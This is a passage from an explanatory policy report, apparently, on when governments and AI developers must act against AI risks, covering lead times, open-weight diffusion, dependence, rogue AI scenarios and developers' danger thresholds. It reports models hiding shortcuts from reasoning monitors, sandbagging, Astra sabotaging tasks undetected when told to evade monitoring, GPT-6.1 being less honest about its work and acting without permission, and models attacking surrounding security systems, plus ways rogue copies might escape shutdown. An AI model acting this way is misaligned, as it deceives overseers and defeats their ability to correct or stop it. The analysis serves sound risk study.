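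With a 33-month lead time, a government that delays its start from December 2026 to December 2027 loses protection if the harm becomes irreversible between September 2029 and September 2030. The panel gave no probability for that year, but its figures imply very roughly a 20 per cent chance of general intelligence by 2039 (80 per cent times 25 per cent), or an average of 1.5 per cent a year, probably less at first and more later. A planner who uses the ratio of 100 is therefore near the point of having to start now, even on the panel's slow timeline. One who thinks a missed deadline is only 20 times as bad could wait, since the limit would then be 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the measure would work and that general intelligence would make the harm irreversible, which many on the panel would dispute.

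It is more useful to plan for a date by which there is a 10 or 25 per cent chance that action will no longer work than for the earliest date anyone can imagine, which would have the same fault as acting on every mere possibility of harm. The less burdensome the measure, the earlier the date can be.

### When the calculation misleads

Nobody knows the dangerous level, but even a large error in estimating it moves the deadline relatively little. If the true level is eight times higher or lower than officials think, the deadline moves by three doublings, or 18 months at a doubling every six months. That error is serious for a single law but much smaller than the disagreement between forecasters.

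A change in the rate of growth is harder to allow for. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* predicts that progress will look exponential for some time and then accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Ability then grows 45-fold in about 26 months instead of 33, and a law that officials began work on according to the original schedule arrives about seven months late. The same group also gives reasons progress might be slower. For example, developers may run short of good training data, and they must train new models before they can benefit from a better method. If doublings take longer, officials will have started earlier than they had to.

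Treating "ability" as a single quantity is also a simplification. A model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at running a long operation in secret. Tests may miss abilities or measure only the models that companies choose to submit. The formula also assumes that irreversibility depends on how capable AI is, but Kokotajlo's persuasion example doesn't require a generally powerful system, and thieves can steal a company's weights at any level of ability. Deadlines for threats like these need to be based on the specific threat.

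Lead times are partly a matter of choice. Officials can draft rules before they need them, hire inspectors early and run several stages at once, and a frightened legislature can act in weeks. Cutting the lead time from 33 months to 9 postpones the deadline by two years. At a doubling every six months, finding that the dangerous level is 16 times higher than previously thought would postpone it by the same amount.

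## What makes countermeasures stop working

A shorter lead time helps only if the measure still works when officials are ready to use it. That requires people to notice the danger, decide to respond and carry out the response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention that any person or society needs to be in control.

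The cycle can break at any stage. People may fail to notice a danger because its warning signs have disappeared. They may be unwilling to act because they depend on AI, or unable to act because those who profit from it block every restriction. Intervention may fail because copies of a model are out of reach, or because a system keeps running without its operators. By December 2026, some of these five processes were well advanced and others had hardly begun.

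### Copies that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or thieves copy them, the safeguards on the developer's servers don't apply to those copies. Suppose a company learns in June that its model is very good at breaking into hospital computers. If the model runs only on the company's servers, staff can block such requests the same day and close the accounts of people who made them. If the company published the weights in May, everyone who downloaded them still has a version without the block. Hospitals can repair their software and the police can arrest attackers, but only one hospital and one attacker at a time.

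Some of the danger fades with time. A hacking model becomes less useful as programmers fix the flaws it can find, but instructions for making a biological virus stay useful for much longer.

The time available for a response depends on how soon an open-weight model can match the best closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on December 3, 2026 with an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

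Other measures show open models somewhat further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months and calculates 4.4 months from METR's measurements of task length. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds the longest lag in hacking and related skills, where the leading open model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

All these gaps are shorter than nine months, the fastest response considered in the earlier lead-time calculation. If lawmakers start work when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, open-weight developers will probably publish a model with the same ability before the law takes effect. Officials may get more warning if they can test companies' unreleased models, since, as Raschka notes, the companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

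Capable models have already spread widely, and governments have so far chosen not to stop this. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government debated banning open weights and decided against it, while a major American laboratory resumed publishing them. A ban would have covered only future American releases, and could not have recalled earlier ones or bound the Chinese developers who currently lead.

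### When the warning signs disappear

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The method works only if the model writes down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the method partly failed. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, but the penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

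Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Someone who monitored the run by counting shortcut-related words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by a quarter. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as these signs, 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

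The run was small and did not feed into any product, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The cause also seems avoidable, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader. A developer that discovers the mistake can remove the penalty and return to an earlier version of the model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

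A developer may not notice the mistake, because the indicator that would usually reveal it improves. A rule that halts training when the written reasoning looks suspicious would fail too, because the reasoning would look cleaner as the behaviour got worse. Cheng adds that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which nobody knew when it came out because the relevant test did not yet exist. Clean reasoning from such a model is therefore less reassuring, although this does not show that the model hid anything.

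### When switching off costs too much

As people come to depend on an AI system, they become less willing to switch it off, even though the off switch still works. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to forecast demand. Its engineers can still make the forecasts themselves, so switching the system off would cost $10 million in extra work and minor errors. Ten years later, the system balances the entire grid, the engineers who could do that by hand have retired, and switching it off would cause blackouts costing $10 billion. At both times, a serious hidden fault could do $100 billion of damage.

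Under the rule for weighing false alarms against missed dangers, C/(C + L), the company should at first switch the system off if the chance of such a fault exceeds 0.01 per cent, but ten years later only if it exceeds 9 per cent. The system is no safer, but the threshold for a shutdown is about 900 times as high. A manager who then refuses to act on a 5 per cent risk would be making the right decision. The mistake would be that the company let its alternatives disappear in the preceding years.

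People already depend on the internet in this way. Factories, banks, emergency services and traffic control all need it, as Vermeer (2025) points out in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND. Shutting it down without preparation would cause massive economic harm, even if the shutdown were meant to prevent something worse.

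Dependence on AI has not gone nearly as far, at least where there is evidence. In October 2026 Google found that AI was taking over parts of its AI research but people remained involved. Integration continues, however, and in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

Dependence can still be reversed, but doing so gets more expensive over time, as with the tax office that let its staff go. An organisation can measure its dependence by switching its AI off for one day each year and having staff do the work. A hospital that gets through the day with longer queues can still switch its AI off if it needs to. If it has to cancel surgery, it has partly lost that protection and knows where to spend money to restore it.

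### Political entrenchment

Laws, licences and treaties fail when the people who profit from AI are strong enough to block them, which can happen even when a restriction would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a safety rule would save each of 300 million people $10 a year in expected harm and cost five companies $400 million a year each. Society would be $1 billion a year better off, since the rule would prevent $3 billion in expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. But each company would hire lobbyists to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would write to a politician over $10.

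RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports how 24 experts in the United States assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025. They had little optimism about most of the measures, grew more sceptical over the study's three rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term. Nearly two years later, political support for regulation had grown, but Congress still had not passed any of the main frontier AI bills.

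The survey is only indirect evidence of entrenchment. The experts doubted whether many of the measures were desirable as well as feasible, and a legislature can reject a bad bill without being under an interest group's control. The decision not to ban open weights is similarly ambiguous, because open models have many supporters who make no money from them.

Voters, courts and scandals can break ordinary entrenchment, though it may take decades, as it did with tobacco. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns of a more lasting kind. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power even where elections are weak. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the revenue and security, a government could ignore its population much more easily, and strikes would have little effect. As of December 2026, nothing of this kind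 has happened on a large scale.

### Systems that run without their operators

An operator normally stops an AI system by disconnecting the computers it runs on. This fails if copies are running on other computers that the operator does not control or cannot find. None of Anthropic's October cases involved a model trying to keep itself running in this way.

Vermeer considers what the United States could do if such a system had already spread around the world and posed an imminent threat to humanity or to the continuity of the American government. He looks at three last resorts that the country might be able to use quickly and alone.

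| Option | Intended effect | Why it may fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics the AI runs on | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can know the effect without trying it | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | The network has no central switch, and a capable AI might find other routes | Severe disruption of essential services |
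| AI programs released against the rogue system | Use up its computing power, or find and delete it | Nobody has built such programs, and the rogue system might defeat them | People could lose control of these programs too |

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions are the least attractive option. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake them for the start of an attack. The explosions could also harm people more than the AI, by destroying the power and communications people need to fight it.

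Attacking the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the others in allied countries. But people need website names much more than software does. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

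Vermeer thinks programs designed to hunt the rogue system are more likely to work, partly because governments could give them entire data centres while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. But people may be unable to control a program that has enough freedom to defeat an unconstrained opponent.

He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore a top priority. His assessment is preliminary and covers only the worst case. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when officials can identify the target.

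Local measures are therefore the ones to prepare, since they work while there are few copies in known places. After that, even a thorough search may fail. If searchers had a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 1,000 hidden copies, they would miss ten on average, and the chance of finding every one would be about 0.004 per cent.

Officials might also lose time working out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

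### Sudden loss and slow erosion

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes decisive loss of control as an open and rapid takeover, such as a rogue system seizing a country's military networks. In an accumulative loss of control, AI causes many smaller threats and weaknesses that build up until some event triggers a collapse. The trigger might be an ordinary banking failure in a country where AI-generated fraud had already destroyed trust in official statements and no bank could operate manually.

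A banking failure would attract attention, but by then the country would have lost much of its ability to recover. Repairing the bank's software would not restore public trust or bring back the missing staff.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any trigger, through a long series of ordinary decisions. This gradual disempowerment does not require a hostile AI system or a single technical advance that transforms society. These institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human participation to function. As AI replaces people in one institution, people's position in the others weakens too. For example, someone who no longer earns a wage also pays less tax, buys less and has less to bargain with.

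*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy would then depend on decisions made outside AI laboratories about how to integrate AI into society and support people who lose their income.

Slow erosion gives no clear warning because each step usually looks like an improvement. A clinic that hands its appointments to AI has shorter queues, and the next clinic copies it. There is no accident to investigate, and the software may be working as its designers intended. Familiar measures such as economic output can rise throughout.

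Slow change is also hard to see from one year to the next. Suppose a health service loses 7 per cent of its remaining ability to work without AI every year. An auditor who compares each year with the one before finds the same small decline. But the service has only 48 per cent of its original ability left after 10 years, and 23 per cent after 20. If it needs half to survive a long AI failure, it falls below that level in the tenth year, without any unusual event to mark the change.

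Several recent papers therefore treat control as a property of a whole society instead of a relationship between an operator and a machine. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated applications overwhelm a benefits office until it can no longer pay people on time, society has lost some control. They add that AI far below superintelligence can cause such a loss, and that a society can lose control in one area without losing it at a higher level. For example, parliament could still give the benefits office more staff.

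The definition is useful for finding weaknesses but too broad to identify an emergency. Its source says that the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter condition, under which handing decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost every realistic way to recover their influence. Until then, they may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

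Long before any harm is visible, officials can check whether those routes are still open. They can ask whether a minister could cancel the contract, whether another supplier or trained staff could take over, and whether a vote in parliament would change what the system does. These checks give better warning than waiting for damage, but someone has to keep making them while everything seems to be going well.

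Whether the erosion will happen is much less certain than how it might. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. A long standstill would give workers, schools and governments time to adapt. But it would not stop organisations from handing more work to the AI they already have, so the criticism weakens the most extreme predictions more than it weakens the concern about dependence.

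### How long AI will need people

AI systems still depend on human labour, which limits what they could do alone. Ajeya Cotra, of METR, calls AI *self-sufficient* if it could maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour, physical or mental. If everyone died, it would have to run the power stations, mine the raw materials, make new chips and repair the robots doing this work. She thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct, at least if it is to survive afterwards.

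In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics and AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software. If so, better AI could make existing designs much more capable. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. Their hands lack the sense of touch needed to pick up a fragile object, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to maintain.

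If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about a million within seven years, 10 million within ten, and 100 million in a little over 13. Lee thinks that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. The two forecasters therefore disagree less about the growth rate than about whether such growth has begun. Cotra also sees a second route, in which a far more intelligent AI develops small biological machines and does not need humanoid robots. Lee doubts that even a very intelligent system would invent radically new technology so quickly.

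They also disagree about *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the workers in the world's chip factories vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories might take decades. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable, and she thinks a sufficiently capable system could learn the rest by trial and error.

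While AI needs people, a system that wants to keep running has a strong reason not to kill them all. This protection is narrower than it sounds:

- It does not prevent disempowerment. Medieval landowners could not have managed without peasants, but the peasants had little say in how they lived.
- It does not stop a person from using AI to make a weapon, or a system from causing a disaster by mistake.
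- It offers no protection from a system that does not value its own survival or misjudges how much it needs people.
- It weakens long before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the present population of AI systems needs tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, a rogue system might manage with people it had coerced or who were willing to help.

Lee accepts a version of the last point. He thinks an AI might be able to run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by giving orders to workers through cameras and earpieces. But he believes it would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. A refusal would be hard to organise if the workers also relied on the AI for food and electricity.

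If Lee is right about the dates, the rogue AI in Vermeer's paper is also a long way off, because Vermeer assumes it can function without human maintainers. Until then, people could stop even a widespread system, slowly and at great cost, by no longer repairing its power supplies and hardware.

### The case that deployment stays slow and correctable

More broadly, Lee thinks anything involving the physical world takes longer than people expect. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Waymo has working self-driving cars, but it still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

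He also expects most automation to be partial. A company can often buy a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. People would then stay in every mine, factory and warehouse for a long time, where they could notice when something goes wrong and stop the machines.

Lee's examples are good evidence against a very rapid takeover of the physical economy. A slower takeover would give governments more time to prevent dependence and keep trained staff. The examples are much less reassuring about software, which needs no factories, spare parts or repair crews. An office can give an AI agent access to its accounts in an afternoon, and copying a model's weights takes less time than delivering a robot.

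Deploying AI slowly also does not guarantee that people can correct mistakes. Gradual disempowerment would be slow too, and a person who does only the last 1 per cent of a job may not know how to do the other 99 per cent. People's ability to correct a mistake depends on how much they can still do without the system, which a factory's owner could test by switching it off for a shift.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would help settle their dispute. Lee would move his forecast earlier if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly while their cost and need for repairs fell. Cotra would move hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to map everything that goes into making and running AI, from mines to power plants, and to track how many people that work still needs.

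## Danger thresholds fixed in advance, and what developers did on reaching them

A developer can respond faster if it decides in advance what measures it will take in response to particular test results. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised AI companies to specify danger thresholds, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Many leading developers have since published such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they share, including conditions for halting development.

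These levels of measured or suspected ability are called capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models at or near one since 2025, so readers can now compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A company that wants a working threshold has to settle five things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with them as follows:

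- *The ability.* OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
- *The test.* Automated tests run on every model that the framework covers. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies.
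- *The trigger.* OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence.
- *The safeguards.* A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.
- *The decision.* A group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, the company's top management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

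| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the laboratory work without people |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
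| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Requiring that a danger be measurable leaves out abilities that matter for loss of control. OpenAI studies whether models can undermine their own safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown, but in 2025 it thought these dangers were too poorly understood to set separate thresholds for them.

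### Proving danger and failing to rule it out

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out on its own a hacking operation that would take an expert 40 hours, and a test of this ability may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A developer that acts only after showing that the model is dangerous must wait until it measures 80 hours, because at any lower result the true figure could be below 40. A developer that acts when it cannot rule the danger out must act at 20 hours, because the true figure could already be 40. If ability doubles every six months, the precautionary developer acts a year earlier.

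The two rules also give developers different incentives to improve their tests. If the possible error grows to a factor of four, a developer waiting for proof can carry on until the measured result reaches 160 hours, while a precautionary developer must act at 10 hours. Poor tests therefore delay the precautionary developer and cost it money, but give the developer waiting for proof more freedom.

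"We cannot rule it out" is a stricter trigger than the possibility of harm, because it refers to a specific ability at a stated level. For example, if a model fails at one-hour hacking operations under good testing, its developer can rule out a 40-hour operation.

The gap between 20 and 40 hours is a safety margin that has to cover growth in ability as well as errors in the test. If the developer tests every three months, ability can rise by 41 per cent between tests. If it then needs three months to install the safeguards, ability can rise by another 41 per cent. Together these increases double ability, which uses up the whole margin and leaves no room for a mistaken score. The EU's code of practice requires a margin for similar reasons.

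When test scores are wrong, they tend to be too low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get better results from the model. A model may also deliberately do worse when it recognises a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model shows only a third of its ability, a score of 19 hours should really be 57, yet it would not reach a threshold of 20 hours. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome sandbagging or assume a cautiously high score.

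Test scores can also rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives scores on a hacking exercise of 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A developer that had set its threshold at 50 per cent and tested only twice a year could easily have missed the crossing.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

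Under the precautionary rule in its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was, in its words, "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The rule first applied to Claude Opus 4, because of the danger that the model might help a novice make a biological or similar weapon.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company did not claim to know that Claude Opus 4 was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. Filters blocked dangerous questions about weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. Anthropic intended the controls to stop sophisticated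 criminals and other non-state attackers. The previous level covered only opportunistic theft.

Anthropic had its response ready in time because it began early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the new safeguards, but the company started preparing them for later models. The main drawbacks were the engineering work and that the filters blocked some harmless questions. Anthropic could also return to the lower level if further tests showed that the protections were unnecessary. The company was right to act on weak evidence, because missing a severe danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

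### OpenAI's first High ratings

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and use software on a person's behalf. MENA TECH reports that OpenAI rated the agent High. This too was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company trained the agent to refuse more dangerous requests and monitored for them during use.

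OpenAI went further with hacking risks. In December 2025 it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High threshold, so it could prepare safeguards without first settling an argument about a test. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in hacking, and within six months its next threshold was in doubt.

Both companies followed the precautionary rule in their early cases, but neither case was very demanding, because the safeguards largely existed already and the companies could still sell the product.

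### A restriction without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. This restriction meant that Anthropic gave up some revenue and smaller defenders had to wait for access.

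Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so no written rule required this restriction. A company can evidently be cautious without a threshold, but if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to. The restriction also stops protecting people once somebody else offers a comparable model, and open-weight models were only about half a year behind on hacking.

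Two months later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to adopt the same kind of restriction by staggering the release of GPT-5.6 and approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, which is faster than any legislature could detect a danger and decide on a response.

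The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI left that standard to be defined later. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it still described the revision as future work.

OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It paused the activities that failed to meet its new security requirements and continued with others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the wider slowdown involved:

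- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold for longer.
- Many other Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more isolated computers.
- New monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If the monitors raised the most serious kind of alert, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was false or were expected to pause the work.

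The threshold caused only some of these setbacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, three weeks after its announcement. It formally rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the meaning of "specified". Under the framework, OpenAI could write the missing standard after the alarm and resume any work that met it. The framework did not require development to stop until all the safeguards were in place or until outsiders had accepted them. OpenAI therefore acted earlier than a rule requiring proof would have demanded, but halted less work than most readers of the framework would have expected.

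The release did not break the framework, which allows even a Critical model to be released once OpenAI decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In December 2025 MENA TECH had described Critical more strictly, as the level at which models would be unsafe for the public.

OpenAI had decent evidence for its decision. When testers used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. At first, only approved testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

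OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests and sometimes sabotage a task without being detected. OpenAI had not seen it do this without being told to. Still, monitoring written reasoning was one of the safeguards that supported the release, and it became less reliable with Astra, the first model that OpenAI considered Critical.

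Astra's high score in hacking is good evidence of ability, because a model cannot fake a working attack, but a low score is weak evidence that an ability is missing if the model can hide it. Developers may soon be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any area for such models, and they will have to rely on safeguards much more than on tests.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, the staff behind these decisions, assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times had recently reported that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its leaders for hacking, biology and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

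Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two accounts agree that senior staff within existing teams now handled the separate subjects. The criticism is that no single team looks at all the subjects together, which could matter for a model slightly below the threshold in several areas. But the reorganised staff warned about Astra within days of the reported change, so the new arrangement did not stop OpenAI from recognising a threshold in its first serious case.

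### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff 2026), citing an interview with Jain for the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less consistently honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

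The reason for this decision was GPT-6.1's poor behaviour, not a new dangerous ability. A threshold based only on ability would have missed the problem, because the model's abilities were much the same in kind as those of a model already on sale. The framework does cover whether safeguards would hold against a model that misbehaves, and the case that they would is weaker for a less honest model, even if it is no better at hacking.

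It is the clearest case of a developer giving something up. OpenAI lost a finished product in a competitive market, at least for a while. In November, OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

### How the promises changed

The companies revised their policies repeatedly as their models improved.

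| Version | Main promise or change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind; define ASL-4 by the time a model reaches ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The levels now refer to sets of safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 comes into use, with no public definition of ASL-4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and safety goals |
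| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and develop further only those rated High or lower |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rate ability and safeguards separately; release High or Critical models if the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Stricter requirements for training and internal use, with the framework under revision |

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises the company for using ASL-3 before it had defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had also determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which was reassuring about that model but left open which protections a more dangerous one would need. OpenAI had the same gap at its Critical level. Both companies described the next level of danger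 before working out the safeguards for it, probably because the safeguards are much harder to design.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic made a smaller change: it narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights. It may have had good practical reasons, since stopping a trusted employee from stealing them is very difficult. But when a developer edits a requirement a week before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether the developer met the original one.

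The February 2026 revision mattered more. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer promised to stop training whenever its own safeguards fell short. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. This is the same difficulty that arose with Hansson's test of alternative causes, and it now appears in a developer's official reasoning.

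OpenAI had made a similar allowance in 2025. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but they still allow the least careful company to lower the standard that the others have to meet.

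Some revisions made the policies stricter. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave self-improvement its own threshold, though it dropped the one for persuasion, and OpenAI's 2026 rules extended monitoring to work that had not been monitored before. Developers can also use revisions to correct mistakes made in the 2023 policies.

Developers generally kept to the thresholds that required safeguards before release, but loosened those that required them to stop development. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop, and OpenAI interpreted its own narrowly. Safeguards are easier for a developer to accept because a filter uses some computing power and annoys a few customers, while a long halt could lose the company its position in the market.

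The two companies also responded differently to that summer's events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pauses days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Yet Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded in its hacking tests. The tests do not show which company was right, and each was free to decide for itself whether to slow down.

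### Models that never leave the company

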